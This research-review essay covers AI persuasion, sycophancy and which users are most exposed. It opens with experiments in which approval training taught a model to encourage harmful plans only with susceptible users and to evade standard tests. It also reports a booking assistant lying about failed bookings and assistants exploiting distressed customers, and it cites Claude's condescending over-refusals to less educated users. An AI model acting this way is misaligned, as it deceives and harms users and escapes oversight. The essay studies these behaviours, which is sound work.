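
Training on user approval can teach a model to encourage harmful plans only with susceptible users, even if they are just 2% of all users. Suppose that encouraging a harmful plan gains one point of approval from a susceptible user and loses one from anyone else. Encouraging everyone would change average approval by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points. Encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.02 points, without losing any approval from the other 98%.

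Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem in the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to fix it, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in one it made the behaviour subtler. A booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings began to talk customers out of their trips instead.

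These experiments now mainly show what can happen. The models were small, no real people took part, and the researchers chose which users would reward bad behaviour. In some settings they deliberately made the rewards unrealistic.

### What researchers have found since

Later work has complicated the idea that approval is the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three tests. Models usually learn to imitate example answers before they are trained on people's preferences. By the end of this imitation stage, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

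This is compatible with the formula, which predicts an increase only where agreement earns a higher reward. It also shifts some responsibility from users' tastes to companies' choices of example answers. But human approval may also influence that stage, since companies sometimes use answers written by existing models, which may have had preference training. And the three models learned from prepared collections of preferences, so the result is weak evidence about live ratings from millions of users, which OpenAI had used. Other evidence is mixed, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) mentions a comparison of 17 models in which this later training did increase sycophancy.

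Companies can reduce sycophancy by training against it. Anthropic examined conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic reports that after it added new training data on giving guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 and also improved on other subjects. The company again measured what Claude wrote, so we don't know how much the change helped users.

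Newer studies test directly for the targeting that Williams and colleagues produced on purpose. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines whether assistants exploit four kinds of vulnerability: distress, money trouble, lack of knowledge and having no one to turn to. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed customers in at most 2.1% of cases in any condition, while the rate for Google's Gemini-3-Flash ranged from 16% to 95%. An operator's choice of model can therefore matter a great deal to a customer in distress, who usually has no say in it.

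## Which people are moved more, and which are served worse

Laws and warnings about AI mostly focus on lasting traits, such as age, education or poverty, rather than temporary crises. A trait can make people more exposed because persuasive chatbots shift their views more, or because ordinary chatbots give them worse answers, which leaves them less able to check what they read.

A *moderator* is a trait that makes an effect larger or smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for moderators in their contest between AI and expert humans, as did Velez and colleagues in their eight-week experiment with a covertly political chatbot. Two smaller studies paid closer attention to individual differences. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed weekly conversations between chatbots and 770 Italians from the Talk2AI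 project. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 adults an AI's answers to exam questions. Most of the answers were wrong, but all came with plausible explanations.

| Study | What it measured | Who stood out | What made no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI's lead over human persuaders | People who agreed less with the proposal beforehand (a lead of 8.7 pp against 3.7) and people who knew less about the issue (7.0 against 5.4) | The other 12 traits |
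| Velez and colleagues, covert persuasion | Change in attitude over eight weeks | Perhaps the chatbot's heaviest users and people who had used AI moderately before | Most traits, including trust in the chatbot (0.060 SD against 0.021) |
| Velez and colleagues, overt persuasion | Change in attitude after one conversation | Supporters of basic income (0.42 SD against 0.22 for opponents) | Not applicable |
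| Carrillo and colleagues | How much people said their opinion had changed | People who trusted AI more, and those who were more agreeable, more extraverted or fonder of thinking | Age |
| Fan and colleagues | Fall in trust when the answer was wrong, on a seven-point scale | People without a degree (a fall of 0.19 against 0.51 to 0.59 for graduates) and people aged 18 to 24 (0.14 against 1.07 for those over 64) | Familiarity with AI, though few people were at the extremes |

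### AI's lead and people's persuadability

The contest with experts gives the clearest statistical results, but they are about AI's lead, which is its effect minus that of the human persuaders. A trait that makes people easier for anyone to persuade raises both effects, so it can leave the lead unchanged.

Suppose trusting people move 16 points after talking to an AI and 10 after talking to a person, while wary people move 9 and 3. AI's advantage over human persuaders is 6 points in both groups, so trust would not count as a moderator of that advantage, even though trusting people move 7 points more than wary people whoever they talk to. Conversely, if AI moves novices and experts 12 points each, but human persuaders move novices 5 and experts 7, then knowledge changes AI's advantage without affecting how far AI moves people.

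The 12 traits that did not change AI's lead over humans may therefore still affect how persuadable people are. The lead itself was widespread. Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by 14 traits into 49 overlapping groups, and AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of them. That is relevant to a campaign choosing between chatbots and canvassers. Someone who wants to know their own risk needs to compare people like them who talked to a persuasive AI with people like them who had a neutral chat.

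Prior attitude may have changed the lead partly because people who already agree have less room to move, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. Imagine that AI closes 25% of the distance between a person's starting point and full agreement, and a human persuader closes 12%. For someone who starts at 20 out of 100, AI's lead is

(0.25 − 0.12) × 80 = 10.4 points,

and for someone who starts at 70 it is 0.13 × 30 = 3.9 points. The two people are equally open-minded in this example, but the lead differs by a factor of almost three.

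AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about an issue, which fits the theory that AI persuades by supplying information, since more of that information will be new to them. The difference was modest, though, and AI still led by 5.4 points among the better informed.

People's confidence may matter more when the persuader is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models argued for true or false positions. In participants' first trials, when their confidence averaged 90, the models succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for a true position and 60% when arguing for a false one. In the final trials, when confidence averaged 47, the rates were 81% and 78%. The first and final trials may differ in other ways, but when the researchers analysed them together, the advantage of true positions over false ones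 also grew with participants' confidence.

### Why the eight-week experiment found few differences

It takes far more people to compare two groups than to measure one average. The covert chatbot's average effect was 0.034 SD, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty) of 0.018. If the researchers split the participants into two equal halves, the standard error for each half would be about 0.018 × √2 = 0.025, and for the difference between the halves it would be

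0.025 × √2 = 0.036 SD.

A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to be statistically significant, so it would have to reach about 0.07 SD, twice the average effect. If the chatbot moved half of its users by 0.068 SD and the other half not at all, the experiment would detect that difference slightly less than half the time.

The lack of clear differences in the study is therefore weak evidence that everyone was equally open to covert persuasion. For instance, the effect was almost three times as large for people who trusted the chatbot as for those who did not, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38).

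The results for supporters and opponents of basic income show that persuadability also depends on the arguments. In the overt conversation, supporters moved further when they heard objections than opponents did when they heard the case in favour. Under covert persuasion, opponents moved further, by 0.057 SD compared with 0.022 SD for supporters. Velez and colleagues link this to the chatbot's difficulty in working objections into ordinary conversation. They had not preregistered either comparison, but the reversal is a reason not to call either side more gullible based on one experiment.

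### Whether only susceptible people are persuaded

Carrillo and colleagues make the boldest claim about individual differences. They conclude in Talk2AI that language models can persuade *only* psychologically susceptible people on social issues. If this is right, most users are at little risk, and protection should concentrate on a minority.

In spring 2025, each participant had four conversations a week apart with the same model and on the same subject (climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation). The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and one from Mistral. Before each conversation, participants answered questions about their personality, their enjoyment of difficult thinking and their trust in language models. Afterwards they rated, out of 100, how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their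 opinion.

People who started out convinced of their arguments mostly stayed convinced. Reported changes of opinion varied more, and a statistical model using participants' traits and features of the conversations explained 34% of that variation. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor. People who enjoy thinking also reported more change. They are more likely to follow an argument closely, which can expose a bad argument but can also make a good one more effective.

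In these results, people with certain traits tended to report more opinion change, which is compatible with some change among everyone else. Ratings between 60 and 90 were also common on the opinion-change question, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a susceptible few are persuaded.

A more basic problem is that the chatbots had no side to argue. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), hidden instructions told the model to point out fallacies in the user's first message, keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the user change the subject. Participants also saw prompts encouraging them to challenge the chatbot. A person who reported a large change might have become more worried about climate change, less worried, or just better informed. The study also had no control group, so we don't know how much change people would have reported after four weeks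 of writing about the subject on their own.

The link with trust may also be partly an artefact of the questionnaires, since people who choose high numbers on any scale would tend to report both more trust and more change. The participants were an unusual group too. Of the 2,644 people who registered, the researchers kept the 770 (29%) who completed everything and passed the quality checks, and people who found the chatbot useless had little reason to return for a fourth conversation.

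Experiments that compare people's attitudes with those of a control group point to much broader persuasion. An average effect could in principle come from a small minority, but the numbers quickly become implausible. In the experiment with professional canvassers, AI moved people by an average of 12.8 points. If only a quarter of them had been susceptible, each of those would have had to move

12.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 51 points

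on a 100-point scale. In the first two experiments of the contest, 48% of the people who had initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Some of them might have changed their answers anyway, but nearly half is a lot of people to call unusually susceptible.

In the levers study, giving the chatbot personal details added only 0.4 points to its persuasive effect, which also counts against a sharp divide. If a few known traits largely determined which arguments work on whom, the gain should have been larger.

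It seems more plausible that AI can persuade most kinds of people, and that their trust in AI affects how much. The evidence that trust matters is suggestive at best, because it consists of Talk2AI's self-reports and the statistically uncertain difference in the eight-week experiment.

### Who kept trusting an AI that was wrong

Fan and colleagues tested a situation closer to everyday reliance on a chatbot. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law, along with an AI's answer to each and a short explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. A Llama model wrote all the explanations, which varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

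In about 65% of cases, people said they had based their rating mainly on the explanation. In those cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59. When people relied on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Explanations that cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone were among the most effective at keeping trust high, while flattery and displays of empathy generally did worse than a neutral tone.

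People without a degree lowered their trust by only 0.19 points when the answer was wrong, about a third as much as graduates did. Graduates may have known more of the answers, because the questions came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily show that education teaches people to resist persuasion. People without a degree might spot more wrong answers in subjects they know from their work, such as plumbing.

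Age and education are also hard to separate in this sample. The researchers recruited participants from an American university and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A 20-year-old student counts as both young and without a degree, so the two findings may partly describe the same people. The researchers compared age groups and education groups separately, so we can't tell from their results which trait mattered.

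The evidence that older people are more sceptical has another weakness. The researchers treated every rating in these comparisons as an independent observation, although each person gave 40. A few unusually suspicious people over 64 could therefore have produced a result that looks very certain. The Mechanical Turk participants had also completed at least 500 tasks on the site, so the older ones probably had more online experience than most people their age.

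Whether people who strongly trust AI count as vulnerable depends on how vulnerability is defined. People who strongly trusted AI at the start lowered their ratings the most when answers were wrong, from 5.78 to 4.61. By the measure used for age and education, that makes them the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they still trusted the wrong answers more than any other group did, so Fan and colleagues count them among the most vulnerable. A person's decision to follow bad medical advice depends on how much they still trust it, however far that trust has fallen. But someone who distrusts everything an AI writes will miss its good advice as well as avoid its errors.

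### Worse answers for some users

The studies above gave everyone similar chatbots and looked for differences in their reactions. Chatbots can also treat people differently. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model.

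Researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the supposed user, and compared its answers with those it gave without a biography. The biographies varied in education, fluency in English and country of origin. One set of 817 questions covered popular misconceptions, and another 1,000 came from science exams.

On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. The drop was largest for users in both groups. The gaps were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's were small enough to be due to chance. For highly educated users, country made little difference to the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama, but Claude was less accurate for Iranians. When the biographies described less educated people, accuracy fell more widely across countries.

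Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. The other two models rarely refused anyone. About 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English. In one, it wrote that a question seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Some refusals concerned practical subjects such as women's health.

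Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may be partly responsible. If people who know little about a subject reward answers that match their existing beliefs, a model could learn to give popular misconceptions to users who seem uneducated. This would be a form of sycophancy based on what the model infers about the user rather than on what the user has claimed. They also suggest that training may make a model less likely to answer when its answer might mislead someone, which would explain some of the refusals.

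The biographies were caricatures, and few people start a chat by describing their schooling, though a chatbot's memory may hold such details. All three models are now more than two years old, so the percentages show how models behaved in 2024 and are weak evidence of how current ones behave.

In a newer study, *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Some prompts stated that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others stated no identity but were written in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English.

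Saying "I'm Black" made the models refuse more often, whereas writing in dialect reduced refusals almost to zero. Answers to dialect prompts were also slightly closer to the Wikipedia passages the tasks came from, but they were more negative in tone, particularly about politics and religion. If commercial chatbots behave similarly, a profile or stored memory that names a user's background could affect the answers more than the way the user writes. The researchers wrote the dialect with AI help and used it only in a one-sentence instruction, so real speakers might get different results.

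Fluency still matters in newer models. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests people had written to chatbots in Chinese and had a model translate each into several English versions of varying quality. They sent 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models. Another model then graded the answers from 1 to 5, using a good translation to judge what the user wanted.

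The researchers scored prompts from 1 to 4 on features such as organisation and vocabulary. Each one-point increase on a feature raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points, so going from the worst score to the best on the most influential feature would add about 0.42 points. Poor organisation and limited vocabulary carried over into the answers, but spelling mistakes did not. People who use a chatbot because they find it hard to write good English may therefore get worse answers.

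This inequality differs from the one in the MIT tests because it can arise from a confusing request, without any bias against the person who wrote it. A human assistant would also give a worse answer to such a request. The user could clarify it in a second message, but Zhou and colleagues measured only the first reply. They note that having to ask again is itself a burden.

Neither newer study repeated the education test or included the leading commercial chatbots. Other research suggests that the general problem extends beyond three old models. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reviews work in which accuracy, reasoning and willingness to answer dangerous questions all varied with the user's identity. In 2026, Timoneda's audit found that commercial chatbots still adapted their answers about abortion to users' politics. It is not yet known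 whether they also give less accurate answers to people who left school early, but rerunning the MIT questions would be an inexpensive way to find out.

Poor service and persuasion could reinforce each other if the people who get less accurate answers are also less likely to notice the wrong ones. So far this is an inference from separate studies, because the MIT study used invented users and Fan and colleagues showed everyone answers from the same set.

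### How the evidence compares with European law

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies when a system's purpose or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques protects everyone.

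The experiments offer little evidence that older people are easier to persuade. In Talk2AI, age was not an important predictor of opinion change, and in Fan and colleagues' study the oldest group was the most sceptical of wrong answers. But Talk2AI included no one over 69, and all these participants were comfortable enough online to join a study. They probably did not include the people a regulator might worry about most, such as an 85-year-old with failing memory.

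Evidence about disability is almost entirely missing. None of the four papers in the table gives a separate result for disabled participants in its main text. Sharma and colleagues looked at acute crises, which are not the same as disabilities.

There is some evidence about how chatbots behave toward people in economic hardship, because *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* included customers with money trouble, but little about how those people respond. Talk2AI recorded whether participants had struggled to pay their bills, but the traits Carrillo and colleagues single out are trust and personality. The Act's preamble lists people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people whose situation may make them vulnerable. Two models refused more often when users said they were Black. This is unequal service, but this ban would probably not cover it because refusing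 to answer someone does not exploit them.

The traits with the most evidence behind them, including strong trust in AI, little knowledge of the subject, limited education and weak English, are not on the list by name. A court might treat limited education as part of a person's social situation, but a wealthy, well-educated person who trusts everything a chatbot writes would be harder to include.

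The list could still be right despite this mismatch, because a law can protect a group whose members would suffer more from being persuaded, even if they are no easier to persuade. A pensioner, for instance, may not have time to earn back the money she loses on a bad investment. Persuasion experiments measure how much people are persuaded but usually not the harm that follows, so they cannot settle whether these groups would suffer more.

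### Children

The largest gap in the evidence concerns children. Talk2AI and the contest with experts admitted only people aged 18 or over, the eight-week experiment recruited registered voters, and Fan and colleagues' youngest age group was 18 to 24.

These experiments leave out children for practical and ethical reasons. Paid survey panels mostly recruit adults, researchers need parents' permission to study children, and few ethics committees would approve an eight-week study in which a chatbot secretly argued with 12-year-olds. As a result, the experiments provide no evidence about the group most people would name first when asked who needs protection.

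Fan and colleagues' data on adults are weak evidence about children. The youngest adults were the least likely to lower their trust in wrong answers, but that may reflect unfinished degrees as much as youth, and a 20-year-old is a poor stand-in for a child of 10. Older research on television gives a better reason for concern, because it found that young children often do not understand that an advertisement is meant to sell them something. They would presumably find this even harder to recognise when a chatbot recommends a toy in the middle of a friendly conversation. However, younger children may not follow the long, fact-filled arguments that work so well on adults, so the methods that persuade them could be quite different.

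Researchers could study how chatbots persuade children without doing much harm. With parents' consent, a chatbot could argue openly for one of two equally good games or snacks, a control group could chat about something else, and the researchers could explain the experiment afterwards. Including several age groups would show at what age children begin to recognise the persuasion and whether recognising it helps them resist.

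## Whether knowing about AI protects people

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. In four surveys, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

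*AI literacy* is knowledge of how AI systems work and what people can instruct them to do. Researchers measure it with tests or self-ratings, and Tully and colleagues mostly used tests. In one study, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI, then rated how much they would let a chatbot write four assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (they would submit its text unchanged). Each additional correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so students with 20 correct answers would average half a point lower than students with 10.

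The proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. When a chatbot writes a love poem, they are more likely to feel awe, which makes them want to use it. But people with more knowledge were keener on AI for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In one of the studies, people who scored lower on AI knowledge also thought AI was less capable and feared it more, so their enthusiasm did not come from a higher opinion of its abilities.

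These are correlations, and some of the measures are indirect. For example, a comparison of 27 countries measured literacy partly by counting AI-related job titles and online programming activity, which reflect a country's programmers more than its public.

In one study, Tully and colleagues asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI product in the past six months, rather than what they would like to use, and averaged the answers. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the four less familiar kinds, such as image generators and health apps. Between very low and very high test scores, the predicted chance that someone had never used one of the less familiar products rose from 50% to 82%. For writing assistants, it rose only from 27% to 35%. This smaller rise could be due to chance, although the link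 was statistically significant when the analysis included the original study's control variables. Inouzhe Valdes concludes that the study shows people trying more kinds of AI product, not a general receptivity to AI.

Careless answers could also produce this pattern. For each of the less familiar products, 65% to 78% of people answered "never", so anyone who clicked at random would tend to report unusually high use and also do badly on the test. Random clicks would distort the figures for writing assistants less, because genuine answers covered the whole scale. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because in the student study the link remained when the researchers excluded people who had failed an attention check.

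None of these studies measured persuasion. A student who would let a chatbot write her history essay might still argue with it about immigration. People who are keen to use AI encounter chatbots' arguments more often, but they aren't necessarily more easily persuaded by them. To test whether knowing about AI protects people, researchers have to change what people know about it and then have a chatbot try to persuade them.

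### A short warning before a political conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a short warning before a conversation with a chatbot. The warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

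In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. A third group in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take.

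| Experiment and warning | Reduction in attitude change, on a 0 to 100 scale | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, general warning | 1.8 points | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Second experiment, general warning | 3.2 points | −0.04 to 6.5 |
| Second experiment, general warning plus the model's side | 3.5 points | 0.1 to 6.9 |

The second experiment alone leaves some doubt about whether the general warning worked, because the estimated range of its effect just includes zero (p = 0.053). Naming the model's side made no detectable difference (p = 0.86), though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. From both experiments combined, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (range 36.8% to 59.5%).

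The percentage is less certain than that range suggests. When the researchers combined the results in points instead of percentages, a warning reduced persuasion by an average of 2.1 points, while people without a warning changed by an average of 8.4 points. That is a reduction of only about a quarter. The averages weight the two experiments and their topics differently, so this figure is not a correction, but it is a reason to be cautious about the claim that a warning halves persuasion.

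Another problem could have made the measured reduction too small. Everyone talked to a persuasive chatbot, so without a comparison group the researchers could not subtract the drift that occurs when people answer the same question twice. Suppose people without a warning move 8 points, 2 of them from drift, and a warning prevents 4 points of movement. The warning would halve the total change but prevent 4 ÷ 6 = 67% of the persuasion.

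The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.8 points out of 100 compared with the control group, and the data are compatible with a fall of up to 2.4 points. People apparently became warier of the conversation but not much more suspicious of AI in general.

### What a warning has to mention

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this is enough to protect them. In the study, 1,500 British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group received no notice, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and an order to hide its persuasive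 goal.

The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with a label identifying it as an AI, and 6.3 when they could read its instructions. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group recognised this, and nearly 30% of the group without a label remembered seeing one.

The notice told people that someone had designed the chatbot to change their minds. Those who read it argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign, which gives an honest campaign a reason to dislike such disclosures. The experiment cannot show which part of the notice mattered, because it revealed the goal, the method and the order to conceal the goal together.

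Telling people that a model is politically biased can also make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence.

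Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, while Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both groups also saw a real photo of Altman with a politician from the party they opposed.

Without a message, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger message, it fell by 0.86 points, making the conversation 28% less persuasive (the 95% range is 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely abandoned the belief was 22% with the message, compared with 34% without it. In the transcripts, people who received the message wrote longer replies and gave more counterarguments, which suggests that they resisted by arguing more.

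A more even-handed notice had no effect. It told people that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that they should treat these systems as useful tools, not final authorities. Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, but it mentioned that someone might have instructed the model to persuade. In these three studies, the messages that worked gave people a motive or a political side to suspect, while those that failed mentioned only that the chatbot was an AI or might make mistakes.

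### Fifteen minutes as a language model

Education could offer broader protection than a warning if people who understand how a chatbot learns can recognise persuasion for themselves. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Train Yourself as an LLM* with LLMimic, an online exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training:

1. They predict the next word in a text.
2. They learn to answer questions by imitating examples.
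3. They choose between two acceptable replies and see which one earns the higher reward.

The exercise takes about 15 minutes. In December 2025, 274 American adults either completed it or watched a video about the history of AI. Each person then chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means it could, and the third recommended hotels, some of them marked "Featured". No real money changed hands.

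LLMimic reduced a chatbot's odds of persuading a user by 42%. A chatbot that would otherwise persuade half of its users would instead persuade 37%. The result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the study was too small to establish an effect for each chatbot separately.

People who had done the exercise also rated their own AI literacy higher than those who had watched the video (55 points versus 51). Neither this difference nor changes in trust explained why they were harder to persuade. People with higher ratings resisted no better than others once the researchers accounted for the exercise and other differences.

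LLMimic may have worked partly as a long warning. It included examples of manipulation, had participants produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and demonstrated how a model can use emotion and personal details. The video about AI's history was a poor comparison for testing this explanation. A better test would compare two versions of the exercise, one with the material on persuasion and one without. If both worked equally well, that would be much stronger evidence that understanding the technology protects people.

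### Why tests and self-ratings can disagree

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI relied on it more. In the study, 407 people in Britain decided whether an invented city should follow experts' advice and set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the assistant's style.

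People with higher self-rated literacy were more likely to reject the budget in their final decision, after the researchers accounted for their first one (p = 0.008). Yet they rated the assistant as slightly less competent, and their confidence in the experts did not fall significantly more than other people's. Yazan and colleagues call the change in decision *reliance* and the change in confidence *persuasion*. The scenario had no correct answer, so following the assistant was not necessarily a mistake.

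This seems to contradict the finding that people with less knowledge are keener on AI. But Tully and colleagues tested knowledge, while Yazan and colleagues asked people to rate their familiarity with seven AI-related items, which partly measures confidence. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel familiar with AI without knowing that it can have hidden instructions, and an engineer may rate her familiarity low because she knows how much she doesn't understand.

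A simple model shows how a knowledge test can be linked to less reliance while a self-rating is linked to more. Suppose knowledge and confidence vary independently and by the same amount. Each extra point of knowledge lowers reliance by one unit, and each extra point of confidence raises it by two. Higher scores on a test of knowledge alone will then go with less reliance, but higher scores on a self-rating that adds knowledge and confidence together will go with more, because confidence has the larger effect.

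The studies also measured different outcomes, so the ratings may not be the only reason they disagree. To find out, researchers would need to have the same people take a test of their AI knowledge and rate it themselves before a persuasive conversation. Until then, we can't conclude that a course makes people safer just because it makes them feel more knowledgeable about AI.

### Why a warning might help voters more than shoppers

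The warnings roughly halved political persuasion, but the "Sponsored" labels in the shopping experiment failed. If the labels had halved the effect of persuasion, the share of people choosing a sponsored book would have fallen by about 17 points, slightly more than the largest drop consistent with the data.

One reason may be that a voter can respond to a warning by keeping the opinion she already has. A shopper with no favourite still has to choose a book, and most of what she knows about the options comes from the assistant she now distrusts. People also know many arguments for their political views, but few have a counterargument ready when an assistant praises an unfamiliar novel.

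Whether a warning appears to work also depends on what a study measures. For example, an assistant's praise might raise a shopper's rating of a sponsored book from 5 out of 10 to 9, while she rates the four alternatives 5. If a warning halves the effect of the praise, her rating of the sponsored book falls to 7. It is still her first choice, so a study of purchases would find that the warning had no effect, while a study of ratings would find a large one. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to a user's physical signals, reviews earlier research in which disclosure changed how people judged AI content more readily than what they selected or shared.

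Salvi and colleagues argue that disclosure rules modelled on ordinary online shopping are not enough for persuasive chatbots. A warning that explained how the assistant talks down other products might work better, because it would give shoppers something specific to check. In the LLMimic study, fewer people chose the hotel chatbot's target hotel after the exercise. This is a small sign that preparation can help consumers, but the difference could be due to chance. None of these experiments tested the same warning on both a political argument and a purchase.

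### Whether warnings blunt accurate information

A warning is more useful if it makes people resist misleading arguments but still learn from good ones. The experiment on perceived bias suggests that this does not happen automatically, because a message about Altman's politics made the model less successful at correcting economic misconceptions. Politicians could use the same method, without lying, to turn supporters against any chatbot that contradicts them. DiGiuseppe and Robison used true statements about Altman to make ChatGPT look left-wing to Republicans and right-wing to Democrats.

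LLMimic also reduced the combined success of the charity, hotel and money-seeking chatbots, not just that of the dishonest one. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had completed the exercise offered the charity more than the video group did ($72 against $63) and the money-seeking chatbot less ($43 against $61). That might reflect better judgement, but the groups were small and included only people who had agreed to pay, and the money was imaginary.

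How much this matters depends on how often chatbots mislead people. Suppose every conversation moves someone by 10 points and a warning halves the effect, whether or not the chatbot is honest. If 10 out of 100 conversations are misleading, the warning prevents

10 × 5 = 50 points of misleading influence and 90 × 5 = 450 points of accurate influence.

With these assumptions, a permanent warning does more good than harm only if over half of the conversations are misleading, or if being misled does much more damage than missing good information. Putting the warning on a campaign's chatbot would do more good relative to harm than putting it on every chatbot.

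A tool that reacts to what the chatbot writes could be more selective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that identifies manipulative tactics during a conversation. It labels suspicious replies, highlights the wording and explains which hidden goal the wording might serve. In an experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful secret objective. Those who had the interface shifted 78% less towards that objective.

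This reduction is larger than any produced by the warnings, although the task was different. In early interviews, people liked short labels under the replies but found a detailed side panel overwhelming, so the final version left the panel out. Everyone in the experiment talked to the manipulative chatbot, so it did not test how well the tool separates good advice from bad. If the tool also flagged an honest doctor's chatbot for mentioning a frightening risk, it could create the general distrust that Smith and colleagues wanted to avoid.

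### Whether the protection lasts

These experiments measured persuasion soon after people had read a warning or finished an exercise or, in DISARM's case, while the warnings were still appearing. They provide no evidence of what people would do a month later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it, and Fan, Ge and colleagues call for longer studies of LLMimic.

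People might forget a warning, or fail to think of it during a friendly conversation about something else. If they see it every day, they might learn to ignore it. To test for these problems separately, researchers could warn one group once and another before every conversation. After a month, they could have a chatbot try to persuade both groups and a third that was never warned. If the group warned once resisted no better than the unwarned group, the warning's effect had faded. If the group warned before every conversation also resisted no better, people had probably learned to ignore the warning.

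For now, much of the protection depends on whoever controls the chatbot's interface. An operator that wants to persuade users secretly has no reason to warn them, and one that must disclose its purpose could describe it misleadingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. Education does not need the operator's cooperation, because people can apply what they have learned to any chatbot. That makes it especially useful to know whether the effects of education last.

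### Technical skill and control

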